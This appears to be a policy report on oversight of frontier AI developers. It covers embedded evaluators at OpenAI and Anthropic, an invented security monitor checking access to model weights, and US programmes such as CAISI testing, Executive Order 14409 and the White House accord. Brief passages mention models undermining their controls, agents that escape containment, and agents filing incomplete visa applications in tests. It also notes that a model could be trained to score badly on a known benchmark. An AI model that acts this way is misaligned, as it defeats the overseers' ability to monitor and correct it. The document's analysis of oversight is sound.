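OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

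**Appointment and pay.** The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

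There is no standard for compliance monitors yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR has broad access at Anthropic. At OpenAI, assessors can use some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, but the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers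 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The reports go to the public after redaction. OpenAI and Anthropic made some concessions to reach this arrangement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Under the final terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information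 or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

METR has no power to stop a company. Hill said she did not know what evaluators were for without such powers, and that they look like an internal compliance department if a company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore them. This is a little harsh on METR, since compliance departments do not normally publish over the company's objections. A published warning can also embarrass a company into acting, though only if it arrives in time and people read it.

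These evaluators are not compliance monitors, because no outside standard binds the company, their reports do not go to a government that can act on them, and most of their work concerns what the models might do, not whether a foreign spy could steal them. The arrangement is still a useful practical trial. Anthropic has shown that a frontier company can give six outsiders laptops and desks without obvious serious problems, although the arrangement is still new.

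In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would also make a security monitor less effective, because employees often know about security weaknesses long before they appear in a log.

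### A month in the life of a monitor

In a hypothetical example, a government office appoints a monitor at an AI company with 3,000 employees and one very capable unreleased model. The standard she applies has four requirements: only people on an approved list may access the model's weights, two people must approve every copy, departing staff must lose access on the day they leave, and the company must report security incidents within 24 hours. All figures in this example are invented.

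The monitor starts with the list of people approved to open the model weights, which has 45 names. She then watches an administrator extract the permissions the storage system actually enforces, and counts 61 people with access. Most of the extra 16 belong to a group that runs the computing cluster and inherited access when somebody reorganised the servers in spring. None of them seems to have known. The company removes access for 12 and gives written reasons for keeping the other four, which she accepts.

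In the second week she turns to the access logs, which hold 40,000 entries for the month. She cannot read them all, so she draws 300 at random, or 0.75%, and asks for the reason behind each. How much this tells her depends on how common the problem is. If 200 entries break the rules, the chance that her sample contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200 ≈ 78%

If a careful thief left only four entries, the chance is:

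1 − (1 − 0.0075)^4 ≈ 3%

Random sampling is good at finding sloppy habits but nearly useless for catching a spy. To look for one, the monitor has the system pick out every large transfer, every access in the early hours of the morning, and every access by someone who has given notice. She also has it add up how much data each person moved during the month, in case somebody is copying the weights in small pieces. She then reads all of the roughly 90 entries this leaves.

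Next she checks whether people who left have lost their access. Payroll gives her 34 names. The badge office adds four contractors, whom payroll doesn't list because an outside agency employs them. She compares all 38 names with the company's accounts. The company closed 35 accounts on the right day and two a day late, but one contractor's login worked for another nine days, though nobody used it. She also asks whether any of the 38 knew a shared password or held a digital key, because closing a personal account doesn't disable those.

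On the 17th, an alarm goes off because an engineer copied 300 gigabytes to another part of the network at two in the morning. The company tells the compliance monitor within six hours. She reads the log, talks to the engineer and his manager separately, and confirms that he was preparing a test due that morning and that the copy never left the building. But only one person approved the copy. The software was supposed to require two approvals, but someone had switched that check off in August to meet a deadline. She has the company switch it back on and asks who else made copies with only one approval while it was off.

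If the engineer's story had proved false, or he had turned out to be in touch with a foreign official, the monitor would have stopped asking questions and called the FBI, because continuing to investigate can warn a suspect or spoil the evidence.

The monitor's six-page report lists each finding with its evidence, repair and deadline. The company has five working days to correct factual errors but cannot change her conclusions. The report then goes to the government office and the board's security committee on the same day, so that neither hears about it from the other. Next month she checks the August gap first, because a repair made to satisfy her may not last.

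### What the monitor does not need to see

The monitor's work that month required almost no secrets about AI. She needed names, times, file sizes and permission settings. She had to know where the weights were, but she didn't have to open them, run the model or learn how the company trained it. She also didn't need customers' conversations, prices or research plans. If METR can judge how dangerous a model is without seeing its architecture, a monitor should be able to check security controls without seeing it either.

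The monitor might occasionally need more access. She could reasonably inspect the code that controls access to the model weights, and in a serious incident she may have to read some of the messages one employee sent. It makes sense to grant this access case by case, keep a record of what she saw, and leave the legal protection of what she learns to separate rules.

Because its scope is narrow, this kind of monitor can do little to protect the algorithmic secrets that researchers remember.

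### Capture by the host

A monitor who spends years in one company may come to share its point of view. This is called capture, and it can happen without bribery. In 2002 the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there. The bank later pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions, some of them involving the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that bars senior examiners from working for a bank they have overseen until a year after they leave the agency. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

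The cooling-off rule addresses the most obvious temptation, the prospect of a job at the bank, but examiners can go easy on a bank for other reasons. The OCC had a resident team at Wells Fargo while employees there opened huge numbers of accounts customers had not asked for. The agency's own 2017 review found that examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming their sales targets, and it found no evidence that the examiners had investigated the cause.

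Nuclear regulators rely more on rotation, which is why they have the seven-year limit. Rotation did not prevent a failure of oversight at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had let the plant run for several weeks past the date its staff first wanted for an inspection. Its inspector general concluded that the agency did so largely to save the owner money. Rotating the resident inspectors would not have helped, because the people who gave way were senior officials elsewhere.

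Bank supervisors also fail by acting too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that an independent review found Federal Reserve examiners were slow to act, and that Michelle Bowman, the Fed official in charge of supervision, said committees had become "a source for plausible deniability". She plans to put one person in charge of supervision in each of five regions. The examiners will stay with their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Bowman announced the plan in October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

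Federal bank regulators have narrowed what examiners may act on. Under a new Fed policy, staff can take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances. Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that cyber risks are hard to quantify this way, according to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told critics that a similar rule at his agency would focus oversight without weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*.

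The test would be a bad one for AI security, whoever is right about banks, because it would leave out the harm a theft does to everyone but the developer.

Cooling-off periods and rotation impose little burden and are worth having, though no one has a good measure of how much capture they prevent. Seven years is too long for a monitor to stay with one developer in an industry that replaces its best models every few months. Two or three might be better, since a monitor needs much of the first year to learn where everything is.

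### Checklist compliance

A company can meet every requirement of a standard and still be easy to steal from. The agency that became DCSA in effect acknowledged this in 2017, when it began to move away from checking every contractor against the same rules. It planned to ask what a spy would want from each company and how the spy might get it. This was a good idea, but it takes far more skill than using a checklist. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency had not worked out what staff it would need or who would do what. DCSA's ratings still start with compliance with Part 117.

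The NRC has had more success with mock attacks, in which a team plays armed intruders and tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. Since 2005 the law has required an exercise at each plant at least every three years. Mock attacks in the 1990s exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Failures are now rare, perhaps partly because plants know the date in advance and can prepare. Even so, the exercises test whether intruders can get in, which is the right thing to measure.

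A monitor at an AI developer could do the same by commissioning a penetration test once or twice a year and comparing the result with her own reports. If she has reported the developer as compliant for six months and the testers reach the model weights in four days, either the standard is inadequate or she has misjudged the developer's compliance.

### Too few skilled people

The GAO also found that DCSA's predecessor could not review about 60% of cleared facilities in 2016. The predecessor agency responded by concentrating on the riskiest contractors, which makes better use of inspectors but means other companies go years between visits.

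AI companies need fewer monitors because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but qualified people are scarcer. Anyone who understands both the developers' computer systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services can earn far more by working for a developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He is probably right about METR's job, which covers how models behave in training and use. Checking access to the weights is a much narrower job, and six people might do it well.

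Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, which may eventually train more people. Another remedy is to have AI systems review the material. METR staff and a colleague from another nonprofit tried this when they investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because they had only six days on site and far too much to read. Mother Jones reports that the work of the investigators' AI agents often left out key details, was wrong or was overconfident. It may be good enough to pick log entries for a human to check. Newer models will no doubt do better, but a monitor should be cautious about relying on a model built by the company it is inspecting.

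### A new target for spies

A monitor's files describe a company's weakest points, which makes them worth stealing. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, disclosed that hackers had accessed its executives' and employees' emails, which included sensitive information about the condition of banks. The hackers had reportedly been reading the emails for more than a year. Some large banks then sent the agency less information electronically, according to press reports. An AI company would have good reason to do the same after a similar breach, and a monitor would be much less useful if the company no longer trusted it with documents.

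Vetting files are an even more valuable target. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The government later moved most background investigations to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), but this still left a large number of sensitive records in one place, and the replacement computer system ran years late.

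Anthropic's arrangement with METR keeps more of the risk inside the company. The evaluators use Anthropic's hardware, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from serving at two companies at once. Barring monitors from working at two companies seems reasonable for security, but having employees watch them does not, because an employee with something to report will not say it in front of a colleague assigned to watch the monitor.

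The monitor at the invented company could follow much the same rules. Her detailed notes would stay on a computer in the building, and the government would get a short report. That report would describe a serious flaw in full only after the company had fixed it or refused to fix it. Officials would have to guard the details of an unfixed flaw at least as well as they wanted the company to guard its weights.

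## How the US government oversees frontier developers now

As far as is publicly known, no US official does at an AI company what the invented monitor did. Instead, different parts of the government oversee developers through agreements, promises and powers, most of them dating from 2026. A small federal office tests developers' models with their consent. An executive order invites developers to show the NSA their most capable models before release. Six companies have promised the president that they will use outside auditors, and a task force is considering whether to require developers to report incidents. These measures are all voluntary, at least formally, but the government can also impose mandatory export controls, which it used in June 2026 to cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models.

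### The CAISI testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements, during the Biden administration. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that CAISI would lead the evaluations.

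It is not clear from public accounts what "access" involves. A developer could give testers a copy of the weights, or it could keep the weights on its own servers and give testers an account there with reduced safeguards. Handing over a copy adds a security risk because the weights could then be stolen from a second place.

CAISI has few testers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that they are widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that their head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which is respectable for such a small office.

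Neither the companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found and none from CAISI. The British institute has more than three times the staff, which probably explains part of the difference. CAISI may also have passed on findings that the companies left out.

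In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had asked for the deletion while they finished the executive order. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, though the testing continued.

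The House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would pay for more tests but would not by itself make anyone act on the results.

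### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access. The text in the Federal Register lays out a process with five steps:

1. The agencies develop the benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
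2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing crosses the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

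The order considers only cyber capabilities when determining which models are covered. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the threshold could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no dedicated funding.

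Developers get some protection for their property, because the government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements seem to cover the model while officials are using it, but nothing in the section requires the developer to guard its own copy. The requirements may also be hard to enforce, because a closing clause, standard in executive orders, rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government in court. A developer that wants a remedy for a leak would need a contract or another law that provides one.

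### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at the end of February. It plans to give the model to a dozen banks, power companies and security firms on 15 April and to the public on 1 June. All the dates and scores in this example are invented.

The developer's own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in common software and write programs that exploit them. In the first week of March, the developer asks the government whether the model would count as covered. Officials run the benchmark, which in this example consists of 50 simulated break-ins with a threshold of 30. The model completes 34, and the NSA's director designates it as covered. The developer learns of the designation but may not learn by how much the model passed the threshold, because under the order officials are to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

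On 16 March, 30 days before the partners are due to receive the model, the developer opens it to government testers. The testers use an account on the developer's servers, under a contract that limits who may log in and what they may do. They find that the model is good at breaking into a control system that many water plants use. The developer and the government add the system's manufacturer and two water companies to the list of partners. The partners get the model on 15 April and have 47 days to repair their systems before the public can use the model.

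The testers in this example saw the model 77 days before the public did, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners. The order also leaves open whether time spent on the benchmark counts towards the 30 days.

Suppose that on 14 April officials decide the water plants need until autumn. The order gives them no power to make the developer wait. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release and no procedure for extending the review. It also sets no deadline for officials to finish and gives the developer no way to appeal the designation. Under the order, the developer could release the model the next day, though it would have to consider what happened to Anthropic in June.

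The developer could also have kept quiet from the start. The NSA could still have opened an account on 1 June, run the benchmark and designated the model, but by then the water plants would have lost their head start.

### The unpublished framework

The order gives only an outline, and the details are in a framework that agencies drew up. The White House met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The following month, a group of organisations asked for the text so that Congress could consult it while drafting its own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed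 what outsiders did not know about it. No published version seems to have appeared by early December.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISSI has a role in the framework's testing of models before deployment. The order had given the Commerce Department only a consulting role, so the civilian testers may have regained some influence from the security agencies.

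Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers that join may still share their models with other governments. The second question matters a lot to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has found flaws in several leading American models.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign state could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. The reasons for keeping the timetable or the terms of access secret are less clear.

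### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, during both training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers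 and makes sure problems get fixed.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company that intends to check its models' activity once a month, and does so, would pass. The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the signatories to agree on standards among themselves. The companies did accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

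All four layers concern how models behave. In the accord, "cybersecurity" refers to the risk that a model will attack someone, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company whose weights any competent foreign intelligence service could steal.

The accord originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the signatories and the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" for its board committee to have reviewed its compliance.

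Anthropic and OpenAI can probably point to the evaluators they have already given access. Any signatory without an evaluator had four weeks to find an auditor, and in a hurry it may well choose a large consultancy that already does other business with it. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has 120 days to report to the president on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the 120 days from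 the adoption of the force's charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. The charter allows an extension.

At its first meeting, the force commissioned a separate report from the president's science advisers. That report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Model theft has no heading of its own but could come under cybersecurity. According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

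Clayton wants a better system for reporting incidents. He said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that the public wants the government to require developers to deal with any harm they cause. He cited tests between May and August in which AI agents from Anthropic, systems that carry out tasks on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems, and he gave the case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. Michael is responsible for building the reporting system, which should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

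For now, federal guidance lets companies decide whether to report incidents. In the autumn, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instruction and undermines the controls on it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. Some state and European laws impose their own duties.

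A federal duty to report would need a definition of an incident, a deadline and a penalty, and the force does not seem to have publicly proposed any of these. Creating the duty may also require Congress to act. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, and officials said that the industry would remain the main manager of risk. This is hard to reconcile with Clayton's phrase "cop on the beat".

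Mandatory reporting would still be useful. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep it quiet, and the FBI can do more with a report after six hours than after six weeks. However, companies could only report what they had noticed, and the best spies leave little evidence.

### CAISSI staff and the White House

On 12 October The Information reported, according to CNA, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions. Another official said the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

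In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the story, does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions. The two reports probably describe the same change at different stages.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could easily happen. CAISI's main weakness had been that nobody had to listen to it, and access to the people who decide on releases could fix that. But a tester who answers informally to a political office would struggle to give that office unwelcome findings. A formal transfer would at least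 leave a record of who could give instructions to whom.

The change also matters to developers, because what an engineer tells a CAISI scientist about a model's weaknesses may now reach officials who can influence the model's release.

### Do companies really have a choice?

The administration argues that companies decide for themselves whether to participate. The June order neither penalises companies that stay out nor authorises mandatory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets the licensing clause as a rejection of calls for an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. A company's participation also doesn't show that anyone forced it. An article in Just Security pointed out in June that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and a developer that participates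 gets security advice and some goodwill in return.

The case that this is licensing in practice rests mainly on what happened over the following five weeks.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

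At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, and it told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The same day, according to Stratfor, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small number of government-approved organisations. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

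Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts most of these events and concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is on the left, and Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the article on the framework's open questions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the order would really create a system of involuntary approval.

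In June the government used export controls against one company and then made a request to another. The order did not bar either step. Its licensing clause limits only how officials may interpret the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Reddy (2026) writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system itself to shape the release of two models, but this is not quite right because the framework did not exist until August.

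The administration's case is therefore correct about the order but leaves out the government's other powers. A developer can decline the 30-day review but not export controls. Once officials have used those controls, they can pressure a developer to accept a delay without mentioning them.

"Licensing" is also an inexact description. An ordinary licensing system, which a developer could reasonably prefer, has published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal. As far as is known, OpenAI had none of these while it waited twelve days for its go-ahead. The government's own testers also had little say. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the result depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

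The events of June are limited evidence of how the government treats developers in general. They involved two companies and a few very capable models, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so its treatment of Anthropic may reflect that dispute more than its general approach. The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence of that approach because OpenAI had no comparable dispute.

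In October, Michael and the other leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan. In the published accounts, they cited no federal rule requiring companies to notify the government at all. The warning covered incidents, not the testing of new models, so it is weak evidence that developers need permission to release them. But it does show how officials can make a voluntary practice unwise to skip. Anthropic has more reason than most to take the warning seriously, since Michael is a senior official at the department it has been fighting.

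The best evidence would be a case in which a developer refused to show the government a covered model, released it anyway and suffered no consequences. No such case seems to be publicly known.

### Security checks, model checks and the missing monitor

None of these arrangements regularly checks whether a foreign spy could steal from a developer.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who sets the standard | Access | Who gets the findings |
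|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models | CAISI chooses the tests, with no binding standard | Each major new model | CAISI, and informally the White House |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models' cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies, in secret | Up to 30 days for each covered model | NSA and other agencies |
| White House accord | Models' behaviour and the company's controls on it | The companies | Whatever the auditor's contract allows | The company's board |
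| Incident guidance | Agents that escape their controls | CAISSI, NSA and CISA | None | The government, if the company notifies it |

None of them is a compliance monitor either. CAISI can report to the government and returns for each new model, but it has no standard to hold a company to and does not study the company's security. The June order supplies an outside benchmark, but the benchmark measures how dangerous a model is, and a high score does not break any rule. The accord's auditor could come closest to seeing how a company works, but the companies set the standard and the auditor reports to their own boards.

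The reporting system that Michael is building would address theft most directly, because it should cover breaches and hacks, but it would depend on companies to detect them. The NSA's help under the president's separate memorandum on security partnerships may also reveal weak protection, but only at companies that ask for it.

The government may therefore delay a model because of its hacking ability without knowing how well the developer protects it. Delay makes that protection more important. While GPT-5.6 awaited approval, a foreign intelligence service could not get access by opening an account, so stealing the weights was worth more than it would be after the launch. Officials who ask a company to hold back a model have good reason to ask at the same time who can copy it.

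## Cybersecurity support: what agencies can offer

If officials are worried by a developer's answer about who can copy its model, they can offer to help secure it. President Trump set out the main American offer in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center.

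The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint test attacks, staff vetting, joint security research, protection for data centres, and technical support similar to what defence contractors get. All of these except vetting are mainly cybersecurity. Because of the word "may", agencies could offer a company just one of these and still comply. NSPM-11 provides no money of its own, and no company can go to court to demand the help.

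### What the 2024 memorandum offered

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. The older text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), committed the government to protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services and giving "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary, but did not specify what that assistance would be. It did give intelligence officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities to help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign state could exploit them. It also made the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing.

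The 2026 offer is more specific and comes from agencies that know more about foreign hackers, but its public text drops two useful things. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, rather than on what foreign spies want to steal from American companies, though a classified annex may cover the latter. NSPM-11 also gives no role to the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testers.

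*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate essays on the memorandum by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. Horowitz finds more continuity than change, which seems right for security support, because both Trump and his predecessor offered voluntary help. Nguyen sees the help as part of a bargain. In his account, the government cannot build frontier models itself, so it attracts the companies with contracts and security partnerships, but it can still threaten to end a contract.

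NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the ability to switch off a system the armed forces depend on. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore still receive warnings, but perhaps only under a temporary waiver. This is an odd basis for protecting a model, because foreign spies can target it during the dispute.

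### After the October deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to name their partners, and a company with foreign customers may prefer not to publicize that the NSA is helping with its network. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was having many conversations with frontier companies, but DiMolfetta reports that he named none of them.

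Other parts of the government have set up bodies that deal with the same companies. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where the government and companies share information about software flaws that AI can find or exploit. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon, according to ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats* (2026). Horizon says participants will scan software, confirm that flaws are real and decide which repairs to release first. Gold Eagle protects AI developers only in the way it protects everyone else who uses the same software.

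The encryption discoveries of December show that companies have a channel to the NSA and use it. The agency said leading AI companies had disclosed the findings, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). In that case the companies were informing the government, whereas Section 4(c) mostly promises government help to companies.

### Threat intelligence

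Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, and what they want. Mitch and colleagues divide it into three levels. A chief executive could learn from strategic intelligence that a foreign state has made the company's next model a priority target. Operational intelligence describes a particular campaign and its methods, so that a security manager can plan a defence. Tactical intelligence consists of details such as the internet address of a hacker's server, which an engineer can block within minutes.

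The company has to provide someone who can receive a warning at any hour, records good enough to search, and a report of what the search found. Even a report that it found nothing helps officials work out who the targets are. In return, the company learns things it could not buy from a commercial security firm, because such firms cannot legally intercept a foreign spy agency's messages.

Many people handle such a warning before it reaches anyone who can use it. In the following invented example, a foreign hacking unit plans to send a fake job offer containing malicious software to four engineers at an American AI company on day 8.

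| Day | What happens | What the warning contains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The NSA intercepts a message between two of the unit's officers | The company, the four engineers, the false recruiter's name, a server address and the date |
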